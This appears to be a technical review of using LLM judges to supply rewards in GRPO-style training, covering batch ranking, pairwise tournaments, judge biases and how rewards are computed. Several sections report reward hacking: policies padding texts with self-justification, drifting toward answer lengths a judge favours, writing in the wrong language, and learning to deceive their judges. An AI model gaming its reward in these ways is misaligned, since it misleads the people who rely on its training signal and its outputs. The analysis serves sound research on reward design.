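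Adding a near-copy of an existing answer may be especially likely to change the judge's choice. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested a model that picks one option from a list, such as the category of a bank customer's question. Adding an ordinary option changed its top choice on 5–6% of items, while adding a paraphrase of an existing option changed it on 15%. A policy can easily produce several nearly identical answers to the same prompt.

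*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements, for judges that grade many unrelated items in one prompt to save money. Five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged whether online comments were harmful and whether students' answers were correct, each grading 2,000 items per task in batches of 25. Putting the same items into different random batches changed 11–22% of the decisions, compared with at most 8.4% for trivial changes such as rewording the instruction. For four larger models, new batches changed 6–15% of decisions. On the easier task of judging whether a review was positive, new batches changed less than 4%.

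The judges agreed with human labels about as well when grading items in batches as when grading them alone, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. Grading each batch in nine different orders and taking a majority vote still left 52–60% of the disagreements between batches, partly because shuffling changes the order of the items but not which items share the prompt.

Xie and Alanwar also edited the judges' replies partway through to test how the other items affected a decision. Replacing the earlier grades with grades from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing the other items' text changed 9–26%. A judge that scores a group of answers in one reply also writes the scores one after another, so a mistake in an early score could affect later ones.

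These items were unrelated, and the judge had no reason to compare them. Context could matter more when the judge's task is to compare answers to the same prompt. *Prioritizing the Best* found lower variance for batch ranking, but every repeat ranked the same group of answers, so the result doesn't show whether a judge would order two of those answers the same way in a different group.

### Preferences that form a cycle

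A pairwise judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no ranking of the three answers agrees with all its verdicts. Tripathi and colleagues looked at cases where either of two Llama 3 judges preferred A to B and B to C. The smaller judge failed to prefer A to C in 10.8% of these cases and the larger one in 7.6%. Wang and colleagues found a rate of only 2.0% for GPT-4o when they averaged over the probabilities of its possible verdicts.

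A group of 8 answers contains 56 sets of three, so an inconsistency rate of 2% implies about one inconsistent set per group, and 10.8% implies about six. The rates could be higher for a policy's own answers, because *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo's preferences generally became less consistent as the models it compared became closer in performance.

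Many cycles seem to have the same cause as order bias. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, judges that contradicted themselves more often when the two answers were swapped also produced more cycles, with a correlation of 0.93. The study concludes that cycles largely reflect the same indecision between close answers. Judging each pair in both orders should therefore prevent some cycles by turning uncertain verdicts into ties.

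If the judge compares every pair, its preferences can form a cycle, which turns clear verdicts into a tie. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each answer wins one comparison and loses one. All three win rates are 1/2, so the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the group also contains an answer D that loses to all three, the advantages are +0.58 for A, B and C and −1.73 for D. The policy then learns to avoid D but not which of the others is best, which is reasonable if A, B and C are about equally good.

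Comparing only some of the pairs can hide the cycle. If the judge compares A with B and B with C but never A with C, then A, B and C have win rates of 1, 1/2 and 0, which looks like a clear ranking. Leaving out a different pair would put a different answer on top. Tournaments that skip pairs to save computation have this weakness. So do methods that compare every answer with one reference, since A gets +1 if the reference is B and −1 if it is C.

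A single batch ranking can't contain a cycle, because the judge has to put all the answers in one order. But separate rankings can still contradict each other, as they did when replacing a third answer reversed the order of A and B.

### Batch ranking in training

OpenPipe's *RULER* is a tool for training AI agents with batch judgments. The agent attempts the same task several times, and a judge sees the records of all the attempts in one prompt. The judge scores each attempt from 0 to 1, and GRPO uses these scores as rewards. According to the documentation, GRPO normalizes scores within each group, so "only the relative rankings matter, not absolute values."

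That is only partly true. Shifting or rescaling all the scores together changes nothing, but their relative spacing matters even when the ranking stays the same:

| Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | +0.84, +0.56, −1.40 |
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | +1.40, −0.56, −0.84 |
| 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |

All four sets of scores rank the attempts in the same order, but the update makes the middle attempt more likely in the second row and less likely in the third. A judge that ranks every attempt correctly could therefore still cause training to wrongly reinforce a flattering attempt by scoring it 0.8 instead of 0.2.

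OpenPipe reports that agents trained with RULER slightly outperformed agents trained with hand-written rewards on three of four tasks. This shows that batch judgments can work as rewards, but the documentation doesn't mention shuffling or report any tests for order bias or other judge biases. It recommends groups of 4 to 8 because very large groups can confuse the judge, but elsewhere it suggests larger groups as a fix for inconsistent rankings. A developer with inconsistent rankings would therefore have to find the best size by experiment.

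Evidence from translation also supports batch ranking. Yang and colleagues' reward model, GRRM, reads two to four translations together, writes an analysis of their differences, ranks them and then scores them. General-purpose judges also ranked translations more accurately when they saw them together instead of scoring each one separately. Across six sets of translations, the average accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56% to 70%, and that of DeepSeek-R1 from 52% to 68%. These figures count a tie as an error unless the translations really were equally good, which puts separate scoring at a disadvantage because it produces more ties. Yu's judges also ranked groups more accurately than they scored single attempts.

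Seeing answers together can help a judge catch a mistake. A Chinese phrase that literally means "seven-five discount" tells customers to pay 75% of the price, so the correct translation is "25% off." When DeepSeek-R1 scored the translations separately, it gave full marks to both "25% off" and "75% off." When it saw them together, the conflicting numbers drew attention to the mistake, and it gave "75% off" a score of 1 out of 10.

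Yang and colleagues then used GRRM to train a translation policy on groups of four translations. They trained another policy with a similar reward model that scored one translation at a time, and had GPT-OSS-120B grade both. For translation from Chinese into English, the two policies scored almost the same, 89.9 with GRRM and 89.0 with separate scoring. For translation from English into seven other languages, the policy scored 65.7 before this training. Its score rose to 83.9 with GRRM but fell to 8.2 with separate scoring, because the separately scored policy often wrote in English instead of the requested language.

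This is a clear case of reward hacking that a batch judge avoided. An English sentence is easy to notice among three German ones, but if all four translations were in English, comparing them would not reveal the problem. The judge therefore has to penalize the mistake while it is still rare. The two reward models also learned from different labels, one from scores Gemini gave to groups and the other from scores it gave to single translations, so seeing the whole group during training may not explain the entire difference.

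Yang and colleagues warn that GRRM may give a high score to the best translation in a group even if all of them are poor. But absolute scores have much the same limitation under GRPO, which normalizes them within each group. GRRM also has a limitation more specific to batch ranking: it was trained on groups of at most four and may rank much larger groups less accurately.

*AffectOmni* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies joint scoring to a model that answers questions about people's emotions and intentions in videos. The judge compares the reasoning in four answers and scores each from 1 to 10. When it scored answers separately, more than 73% of the scores fell between 9 and 10. Joint scoring raised the average spread within a group, relative to the mean score, from 0.049 to 0.138.

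A wider spread of scores doesn't necessarily mean better judgments. The judge is prompted to differentiate between the answers, so it may give them different scores even when they are equally good. The policy's accuracy rose from 69.78% with separate scoring to 71.89% with joint scoring, but the same two figures appear in another comparison in the paper, where 69.78% is the result with a reward for attention to people and 71.89% is the result after adding a second reward for describing events in order. The improvement may therefore come partly or entirely from the second reward.

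## Do win rates and ranks make better rewards than scores?

In most direct tests, policies trained on win rates or ranks do better on benchmarks than policies trained on absolute scores. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from comparing answers, because switching to comparisons also changes the size of the rewards and sometimes what the judge sees. Converting verdicts to rewards can also give even a very slight preference, if the judge holds it consistently, as much influence as a large difference in quality.

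### From verdicts to rewards

GRPO needs one number for each answer, but a pairwise judge only picks the better of two answers. The simplest way to convert these choices into rewards is a round-robin: the judge compares every pair, and each answer's reward is its win rate. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of wins instead, which gives the same advantages after group normalization.

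Comparing every answer with a single anchor takes less compute. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the answer that the policy writes when it always picks the most likely next token as the anchor. The judge compares the rest of the group with this anchor and scores both answers in each pair, and these scores determine the ranking. However, the judge never directly compares two answers that both beat the anchor.

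The method that Zhang and colleagues prefer, seeded elimination, adds a knockout tournament:

1. Comparisons with the anchor produce a provisional ranking.
2. The highest-ranked answer meets the lowest-ranked one, the second-highest meets the second-lowest, and so on. This keeps strong answers from eliminating each other early.
3. Winners advance until one answer is left. An answer's final rank depends on how far it got, with its average score as a tiebreaker.

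*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs answers at random and gives an answer one point for each win. In a knockout tournament of 8 answers, the winner gets 3 points, the runner-up gets 2, the two losing semifinalists get 1 each and the other four get none. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best answer has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best one in the first round and finishing with no points. Repeating the tournament with new draws reduces the effect of luck.

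*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) obtains ranks without comparing answers directly. A reward model scores each answer separately, and the algorithm keeps only the order of the scores. The best answer gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them.

| Source of the reward | Judge calls for a group of 8 |
|---|---|
| Absolute scores, or ranks computed from them | 8 |
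| Comparison with one anchor from the group | 7 |
| One knockout tournament | 7 |
| Seeded elimination | 14 |
| Three knockout tournaments | 21 |
| Round-robin | 28 |

These figures assume one call per comparison. Zhang and colleagues judge every pair in both orders to offset order bias, which doubles the number of calls.

### How ranking strengthens a faint bias

Suppose the policy writes four equally good answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and a pairwise judge always prefers the longer one. The table compares the resulting win rates with two kinds of absolute score from a judge that adds 0.02 points for every extra 100 words.

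| Reward | Values, shortest to longest | Advantages | Advantages without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number score | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Fractional score | 6.00, 6.02, 6.04, 6.06 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −0.03, −0.01, +0.01, +0.03 |
| Win rate | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −0.50, −0.17, +0.17, +0.50 |

Tied scores would have given the policy no signal, which is correct for equally good answers. The win rates push it toward longer answers as strongly as they would if the judge valued 100 extra words at two points instead of a fiftieth of a point, because a win doesn't record its margin.

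Fractional scores have the same problem under standard GRPO, but developers can mostly fix it by not dividing by the standard deviation. This fix doesn't work for win rates, which here run from 0 to 1 no matter how small the judge's preference is.

The more consistently a judge prefers one kind of answer, the more strongly training favors it. In a group of two, the winner gets an advantage of +1 and the loser −1. If the judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the longer answer's average advantage is +0.2. If the judge always picks the longer answer, the average is +1.

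Methods that make comparisons more reliable can therefore strengthen a bias. Wang and colleagues have the judge compare each pair several times and use the majority verdict. If the judge picks the longer answer 60% of the time, a majority of five votes picks it 68% of the time, and the longer answer's average advantage rises from +0.2 to +0.37. Voting strengthens accurate preferences in the same way.

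Wang and colleagues also use the votes to resolve cycles. Suppose the judge prefers A to B by 5 votes to 0, B to C by 4 to 1, and C to A by 3 to 2. Their method accepts the most lopsided verdicts first and drops the one that completes the cycle, which gives the order A, B, C. The policy then gets a training signal that the cycle would not have provided, but the signal may depend on a preference as weak as 3 votes to 2.

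Allowing ties offers some protection. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, train agents to use tools safely. Their judge can declare two attempts equal, in which case each gets half a win. If all the comparisons in a group are ties, the advantages are zero. The judge in *Tournament-GRPO* must always name a winner, even when two answers are equally good. But the option to declare a tie helps only if the judge uses it, and the judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested rarely did, even when a tie was correct.

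### ArenaRL and what its judge could see

Zhang and colleagues argue that absolute scores become less useful as a policy improves, because its answers grow more alike and the judge gives them scores in a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. For one example prompt, they had the judge score the same group of answers repeatedly, and the noise in each answer's score was about as large as the spread between answers. With that much noise, GRPO would reinforce many answers by chance.

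The agent was an 8-billion-parameter model trained to plan trips with tools for maps, flights and trains. It was tested on Open-Travel, a set of 250 requests in Chinese. Two judges compared its work with that of a strong commercial model, and its win rate is the share of decided comparisons it won. The win rate was 16.4% before reinforcement learning, unchanged after GRPO with absolute scores, and 41.8% after training with seeded elimination and groups of 16.

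However, during training, the judge in ArenaRL read the agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as its answer, while the judge in the GRPO runs read only the answer. The test judges also evaluated the reasoning, so ArenaRL trained the agent on something the test measured and GRPO didn't. A run in which the judge scored each attempt separately, including its reasoning and tool calls, would have shown how much comparing attempts contributed.

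The difference in material probably matters less for writing, where the policy has no tools. On three writing benchmarks, the average score was 72.2 before reinforcement learning, 73.6 after GRPO and 80.3 after ArenaRL. These benchmarks score texts one at a time, so comparison-based training has an advantage even on tests that don't use comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues also compared five ways of organizing the tournament, with groups of 8 and the same kind of judgment in each:

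| Tournament | Comparisons | Win rate on Open-Travel |
|---|---|---|
| One anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round-robin | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeded elimination's average came within half a point of the round-robin's, with half as many comparisons. But results varied widely between tasks. Of the five tournaments, seeded elimination was the best for finding nearby places, at 69.9%, and the worst for comparing means of transport, at 22.9%. Small differences between the averages are therefore weak evidence that one tournament is better.

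Group size had a larger effect than most of these choices. With seeded elimination, the win rate rose from 20.8% for groups of 2 to 32.5% for groups of 8 and 41.8% for groups of 16. A larger group is more likely to contain an unusually good attempt, which the ranking can reinforce.

### Tournament-GRPO and the way scores are combined

*Tournament-GRPO*, from May 2026, provides a fairer comparison because every method used the same judge, prompts and number of answers. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, to search the web and write research reports. The judge was the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which used a rubric of five to seven items for each prompt. It then graded the trained models on Deep Research Bench, a set of research tasks. The last column gives a different judge's grades for the models from the first epoch (one pass through the training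 prompts).

| Reward | After one epoch | After two epochs | After one epoch, different judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.13 | – | 14.12 |
| One overall score, GRPO | 38.60 | 32.14 | 30.45 |
| Rubric scores, GRPO | 42.79 | 41.20 | 24.22 |
| Rubric scores, GDPO | 40.61 | 50.71 | 33.53 |
| Round-robin win rate | 46.25 | 50.57 | 35.50 |
| Best tournament | 52.28 | 55.09 | 43.06 |

After one epoch, win rates beat every kind of absolute score, and the best tournament beat win rates by 6 points. The policy trained on one overall score then got worse and ended the second epoch where it had started.

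The GDPO result complicates this picture, because GDPO uses absolute rubric scores and still matched the win rates after two epochs. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, introduced the method for training with several rewards at once. GRPO adds the rewards first and normalizes the total. GDPO normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the results:

A_i = Σ_k (r_ik − mean(r_k)) / std(r_k)

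Here r_ik is the reward of answer i on criterion k. A final step rescales the advantages across all the prompts in the batch. For example, suppose a group of two answers is graded on two pass-or-fail criteria, and one answer fails both. GRPO gives the other answer an advantage of +1 whether it passes one criterion or both. Before the final rescaling, GDPO gives it +1 for passing one and +2 for passing both.

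GDPO also prevents the criterion with the widest scores from determining the result. Suppose a judge scores four answers for coverage and accuracy:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 6.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 6 |
| GRPO advantage | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| GDPO advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the half-point difference in accuracy is real and important, GDPO gives accuracy the influence it should have, but if the difference is judge error, GDPO enlarges that error enough to cancel a four-point difference in coverage. GDPO amplifies near-ties in this way on every rubric item separately.

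The way scores are combined can matter as much as the choice between scoring and comparing. The two rubric methods used the same judge questions, yet GDPO finished the second epoch 9.5 points ahead of GRPO, about the same lead that win rates had over GRPO. But GDPO was 2 points behind GRPO after the first epoch, so its advantage wasn't stable. It also needs many judge calls, since scoring 8 answers on five to seven items takes 40 to 56.

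Win rates also change how much quality counts relative to other rewards. Yang and colleagues add a reward of 1 when an answer follows the required format. Suppose four answers score 8, 7.5, 7 and 6.5 out of 10, and the last one breaks the format. Divided by 10, the scores add between 0.65 and 0.8 to the reward, so the format reward dominates. The best answer's advantage exceeds the third's by only 0.21. Win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 raise that difference to 0.88. Multiplying the differences between scores by a constant would have a similar effect without comparisons. None of the works cited here tests how much of the gain from win rates comes from this greater weight on quality.

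### How reliable is the tournament result?

The best tournament score in the table comes from the best of ten settings. Yang and colleagues tried two tournament structures, one that pairs the answers and one in which the judge picks the best two of four. They repeated each tournament 1, 2, 3, 4 or 8 times per group. After one epoch, the ten settings scored between 41.17 and 52.28 and averaged 47.1, less than a point above the single run with win rates. After two epochs, they averaged 51.8, about a point above both win rates and GDPO.

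The order of the settings also changed erratically between epochs. With paired answers, three repeats scored 6 points higher than four after one epoch but 7 points lower after two. Judging the best two of four with eight repeats gave the lowest score of the ten settings after one epoch and the highest after two. More repeats should make a ranking less dependent on chance, so there is no obvious reason for a fourth repeat to lower the score by 6 points after one epoch.

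Yang and colleagues suggest that different structures suit different stages of training. The differences could also plausibly be due to chance, because each result comes from a single training run. They graded some of the finished models three times and found almost no variation, but this shows only that the grading is consistent. Training the same setting several times would show whether a 6-point gap between identical runs is unusual.

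On a second benchmark, of professional health questions, the differences were much smaller. The best absolute reward reached 50.55, win rates 51.69, and the tournaments between 51.05 and 52.54.

### Nine rewards under one judge

*RankBuffer*, from September 2026, includes a broader comparison. It trained Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, on 1,000 prompts with groups of 8, using the same judge throughout. The table gives the average score on four benchmarks of open-ended answers and how much text the judge read and wrote during training.

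| Reward | Average score | Judge tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric scores, GDPO | 48.6 | 87 |
| Wins against seven fixed anchors | 51.6 | 201 |
| One overall score, GRPO | 53.1 | 25 |
| Ranks from round-robin win rates | 56.4 | 188 |
| Three knockout tournaments | 56.8 | 157 |
| RankBuffer | 57.3 | 89 |
| Seeded elimination | 57.5 | 155 |
| Number of round-robin wins | 57.7 | 201 |

The ninth reward, from a variant of GRPO called DAPO, was the best of the absolute methods at 53.4.

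Most of the comparison-based rewards beat DAPO, the best absolute method, by 3 to 4 points. The untrained model averaged 35.0, so GRPO with absolute scores improved on it by about four-fifths as much as RankBuffer did. Seeded elimination led GRPO by 4.4 points here, compared with 25 on Open-Travel. The tasks differ, but the smaller lead is consistent with the suspicion that much of ArenaRL's advantage came from the information available to its judge.

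GDPO did worse than GRPO in this test, so its strong second epoch in *Tournament-GRPO* looks less like a general result. The order among the ranking methods may also mean little, because two of them, counting round-robin wins and ranking answers by round-robin win rate, use the same comparisons and give nearly the same rewards, yet their scores differ by 1.3 points.

The RankBuffer method reduces the cost of ranking by keeping old answers as reference points:

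1. For each prompt, the system stores a few earlier answers in order of quality, starting with four.
2. The judge reads the stored answers and one new answer, then decides where the new one belongs.
3. If several new answers belong in the same gap, the judge ranks them together.
4. The system adds new answers at the ends of the scale and in crowded gaps. It removes stored answers that have stopped being useful.

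This took about 9 judge calls per group, compared with 28 for a round-robin. When the researchers stopped updating the stored answers after the first epoch, the average fell from 57.3 to 55.0. A policy that beats every stored answer gets no further information from them. The same problem may explain the weak result for seven fixed anchors, although that test adapted the method of Wang and colleagues, who take their anchors from a reference policy.

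### Is it the comparison or the conversion to ranks?

One *RankBuffer* experiment hid the text of the stored answers from the judge but still converted its judgments to ranks. The judge placed each new answer on the same scale, seeing only the stored answers' labels. The score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with reference answers, fell from 82.8 to 51.9, below the 72.7 that GRPO had reached with absolute scores. Seeing other answers therefore helped a great deal, but the test probably exaggerates the benefit, because a scale made of labels alone gives a judge less guidance than an ordinary scale from 0 to 10.

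GOPO changes only how scores are converted into rewards, keeping their order but discarding the size of their differences. Choi and colleagues trained models on summaries and conversations, using the same reward models for GOPO and GRPO, and had GPT-5 compare the results. With the largest policy (8 billion parameters), GOPO won 52–61% of the comparisons on summaries and 46–59% on conversations, depending on the training step and how randomly the answers were sampled. Discarding the size of the differences therefore did little harm and often helped slightly.

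GOPO also reached GRPO's best reward on held-out prompts in about half as many steps. Some of this speed may come from larger updates. In a group of 8, GOPO's advantages are evenly spaced from +2 to −2 and have a standard deviation of 1.31, compared with 1 for GRPO's. Choi and colleagues prove that larger advantages increase the random part of the gradient, and observe that GOPO moves the policy away from its starting point faster. Raising GRPO's learning rate by about 31% would be a simple test of whether ranks help beyond making updates larger.

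Ranks limit the damage from one badly wrong score. In the earlier example, where the worst of four answers got a 25 instead of a 5, GRPO gave the best answer an advantage of −0.49. Ranks normalized the same way, with tied answers sharing a rank, would give it +0.47. The answer with the mistaken score would still get the largest advantage, so ranking protects the other answers more than it corrects the error.

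Agarwal and colleagues report that pairwise comparison beat an absolute judge on most of their safety measures. Their absolute judge could only label an attempt appropriate or inappropriate, which must have produced ties in many groups. The result shows the value of finer distinctions, which an absolute judge with a longer scale might also have provided.

*RRC* takes both its number-of-wins reward and its baseline reward from a judge that compares answers. The baseline compares each answer with one reference and uses the judge's probability of preferring that answer as the reward. Replacing those probabilities with rewards from rankings raised the score on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.8% to 41.3%, and on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult prompts, from 8.0% to 11.2%. Neither reward used an absolute judge, so these results are evidence only for one way of using comparisons over another.

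### Comparing scores without discarding their size

Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, a paper from October 2026, take the opposite approach to ranking. They keep the size of each difference and reduce its influence when the scores are uncertain. The judge's assessment of each answer goes to a small prediction model trained on answers of known correctness. The prediction becomes an interval, such as 0.71 to 1.00, whose width reflects how wrong earlier predictions were. The algorithm then compares the intervals in pairs:

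A_i = (1/G)·Σ_j [λ / (h_i + h_j + λ)]·(c_i − c_j)

Here c is the middle of an interval, h is half its width and λ is a constant. The formula gives less weight to a difference between two uncertain scores, and it keeps small differences small because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If every interval is a single point, the advantage is the score minus the group average.

This weighting can change the sign of an advantage. In one group of 8, a correct answer had an interval centered at 0.738, just below the group average of 0.740. Ordinary subtraction would have given it an advantage of about −0.002, which discourages the answer, but the weighted formula gave it about +0.003. Both advantages are tiny, so this example shows that a reversal is possible but not that it matters much.

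On a synthetic task, the method was 39.4% accurate, compared with 31.8% for the best method that used a single number from each interval. With three runs each and standard deviations of 8 and 14 points, that difference could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on labeled mathematics problems and unlabeled questions from other subjects. It averaged 42.7% on mathematics tests and 56.6% on the others, while the strongest competing method with the same amount of labeled data averaged 40.6% and 52.9%.

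These tests have known answers, so the improvement can't come from matching a judge's preferences. But much of the correction probably comes from the labeled examples, which let the prediction model learn when the judge's assessments are misleading. A developer training a model to write essays or give advice rarely has labeled examples.

### Higher scores and less bias

A benchmark score can rise because answers improve or because the policy has learned the grader's preferences. These causes are hard to tell apart when the same model supplies the rewards and grades the results, as in the *RankBuffer* experiments and the main *Tournament-GRPO* results. If that model gives longer answers higher scores, a reward that makes the policy's answers grow longer more quickly will look like a better reward. ArenaRL used its training judge as one of two test judges and reported win rates averaged over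 both.

The test format may also favor rewards based on comparisons. RankBuffer's largest gain over GRPO was 10 points on AlpacaEval 2, where the judge compares answers, while its gains on the other three benchmarks were 2 to 3 points. If irrelevant features sway a judge more in comparisons than in scores, a model trained with comparisons could learn to produce those features and then be rated higher for them on a test that also uses comparisons. But Arena-Hard v2 also uses comparisons, and the gain there was only 2.7 points.

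*Tournament-GRPO* provides a partial check by evaluating policies again with a different judge. Win rates still beat every absolute method, and all four tournament settings that Yang and colleagues retested still beat win rates, so the gains did not come only from matching one judge's preferences. GRPO with rubric scores fell from first to last among the absolute methods, which suggests that this policy had learned habits that appealed mainly to the judge it was trained with.

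But both judges were Qwen models, so switching between them would not remove a preference they share. Yang and colleagues warn that tournaments do not eliminate judge errors. GOPO's test separates training from grading more clearly because its reward models and its grader, GPT-5, came from different developers. Its gains were also among the smallest. The best evidence for RRC is an improvement from 52.9% to 57.3% on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge with known answers. Flattering a judge can't explain that improvement, but the improvement is weak evidence about the effects of length or tone in open-ended writing.

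Zhang and colleagues also checked their test judges against people, who agreed with 73.9% of the verdicts. They take this as a sign that ArenaRL did not simply overfit to its training judge. However, an overall agreement rate can't rule out a bias, because it doesn't show whether the remaining verdicts mostly favor one kind of plan. If most of those verdicts favored the longer plan, a policy could gain many points by writing longer plans while the agreement rate stayed high.

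## Do models trained on comparisons exploit their judges less?

In several experiments, policies trained on comparisons exploited their judges less than policies trained on absolute scores. But most of these experiments also changed the judge or the training settings. In the most detailed one, both kinds of policy learned to deceive their judges.

### How a small bias adds up

A simple model of training shows how fast a policy drifts toward a feature that its judge favors. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of an answer by e^(ηA), where A is the answer's advantage and η is a small step size, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The new probability of answer y is then approximately

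π(y)·[1 + η·(A(y) − E[A])]

Let z measure a feature of the answers, such as length. Multiplying each answer's new probability by its z and adding up the results gives the new average of z. It differs from the old average by

η·(E[A·z] − E[A]·E[z]) = η·Cov(A, z)

With GRPO's normalized advantages, the covariance of A and z is Cov(r, z)/std(r), which equals the correlation between reward and feature times the spread of the feature:

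change in average z = η·corr(r, z)·std(z)

A real update is more complicated, because changing a model's parameters to favor one answer also affects similar answers. But the formula shows what the drift depends on.

Suppose a policy's answers to a prompt average 300 words with a standard deviation of 50, the correlation between reward and length is 0.2, and the step size is 0.01. Each update then adds 0.01 × 0.2 × 50 = 0.1 words to the average, so 1,000 updates add 100 words if the correlation and standard deviation stay the same. That correlation means length accounts for only 4% of the variance in rewards, so a judge could be right about quality most of the time and still make the answers a third longer.

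The size of the rewards doesn't appear in the formula, so under standard GRPO, comparisons can slow the drift only by weakening the correlation between reward and feature. They don't always do so. In the earlier example of a judge that favors assertive answers, one group contained plain and assertive answers of quality 5 and 7. The correlation between assertiveness and reward in that group is 0.05 for probability-weighted scores and 0.45 for win rates, so win rates would make the policy more assertive about nine times as fast. When all the answers are equally good, both correlations are 1. But if comparing answers helps a judge recognize quality, quality accounts for more of the variance in rewards and the correlation with assertiveness falls. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

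### Why the drift continues

The drift continues even after every answer has grown longer. Subtracting the group average cancels any bonus that the answers share, but the answers still differ in length, and the judge still favors the longer ones. When the average reaches 400 words, a 350-word answer that used to be longer than average is shorter than average, and the judge favors a 450-word answer over it. In the formula, the drift depends on the spread of the lengths but not on their average, so if the spread stays the same, the drift is as fast at 400 words as it was at 300. If the spread grows in proportion to the average, the drift speeds up, and the average reaches about 420 words after 1,000 updates.

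The drift stops if the correlation between reward and length falls to zero. With absolute scores, the covariance of score and length is Cov(q, z) + b·Var(z), where q is quality, z is length, and b is the number of points the judge adds per word. It reaches zero when an extra word lowers quality by as much as the judge adds for it. Suppose the best length is 300 words, quality falls with the square of the distance from that length, and a 500-word answer is one point worse than a 300-word answer. A judge that adds 0.01 points per word then pushes the average length to 500 words. The extra 200 words earn two points from the judge, so the answers score one point higher even though they are one point worse.

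Good progress early in training doesn't rule out this outcome. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) studies policies that receive the sum of two rewards, such as one for being correct and one for being brief. In one calculation, a policy starts with a 45% chance of trying to be correct, a 5% chance of trying to be brief and a 50% chance of doing something that earns nothing. Trying to be correct earns 1.01 on average, while trying to be brief earns 1.10 because brevity is easier to achieve. At first, the policy tries to be correct increasingly often, since that earns much more than nothing. Later, it shifts towards brevity, which earns slightly more, and ends up trying only to be brief.

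Li and colleagues prove that this happens from any starting point, and they get the same result in calculations that don't divide by the standard deviation. The proof assumes averaged updates and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. It covers combined rewards rather than comparisons. However, a biased judge's score is also a sum of two parts, one for quality and one for a feature that may be easier to produce.

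### Less padding in Writing-Zero

The clearest measurements of padding come from *Writing-Zero*, in which Jia and colleagues trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model to write in Chinese. One was trained with a reward model that scored each text separately, and the other with a pairwise judge. The table gives the average length of each version's texts and of the passages in which it explains how well it met the request. The paper's table doesn't give a unit for length.

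| Policy | Length | Self-justification |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores, GRPO | 1,872 | 417 |
| Pairwise comparison, BRPO | 1,292 | 58 |
| Fine-tuned on examples, no reinforcement learning | 1,251 | 125 |

The policy trained on comparisons wrote texts that were 31% shorter and contained 86% less self-justification. Self-justification accounts for about three-fifths of the difference in length. The policy's texts were about as long as those of a model that had only imitated examples, which suggests that it hadn't drifted far toward longer texts. But Jia and colleagues don't give the length of the original model's texts, so how far each policy drifted from its starting point is unknown.

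The policy trained on absolute scores padded its texts, and early in training some of its responses also turned into gibberish. It still scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark graded by a model, higher than any other model in the comparison. On the researchers' own test, whose grader agreed well with people, it scored 2.83, while the policy trained on comparisons scored 3.84.

The experiment compares two complete training systems, so it can't show how much the comparisons contributed. The pairwise judge wrote out principles and a critique before its verdict, while the reward model only produced a number. The judge's training data came from about 10,000 carefully selected pairs of texts, and the reward model learned from about 200,000 pairs. The training algorithms differed too. BRPO, which compares each answer with a randomly chosen one, also skips prompts with verdicts that are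 too one-sided. GRPO can lengthen poor answers regardless of what the judge prefers.

Surprisingly, the pairwise judge was less accurate than the reward model. On two sets of writing samples, it picked the better text 57.5% and 54.8% of the time, compared with 64.7% and 62.8% for the reward model. The drift formula suggests an explanation. A judge that makes many unrelated errors gives the policy little to exploit, so it can do less harm than a judge that makes fewer errors but mostly in favor of long texts. Jia and colleagues didn't measure either judge's preference for length, so this remains a guess.

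The advantage was also much smaller when training started from a model that had already learned from examples. People compared 166 pairs of texts from the two resulting policies and rated 120 of the pairs equal. They preferred the policy trained on comparisons in 28 pairs and the other policy in 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Separating the judge from the form of the reward

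Experiments with image generators come closer to isolating the effect of comparisons. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with GRPO on groups of eight images. With absolute scores from the reward model HPSv2, the colors became heavily oversaturated after about 160 steps. With scores from another model, UnifiedReward, the images became unnaturally dark. The scores kept rising in both cases. Neither problem appeared when a pairwise judge compared the images and each image's win rate served as its reward.

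Wang and colleagues blame the "illusory advantage" that comes from nearly tied scores, and argue that win rates avoid it because they are more spread out. But GRPO also divides win rates by their standard deviation, so a wider spread by itself does not change the advantages.

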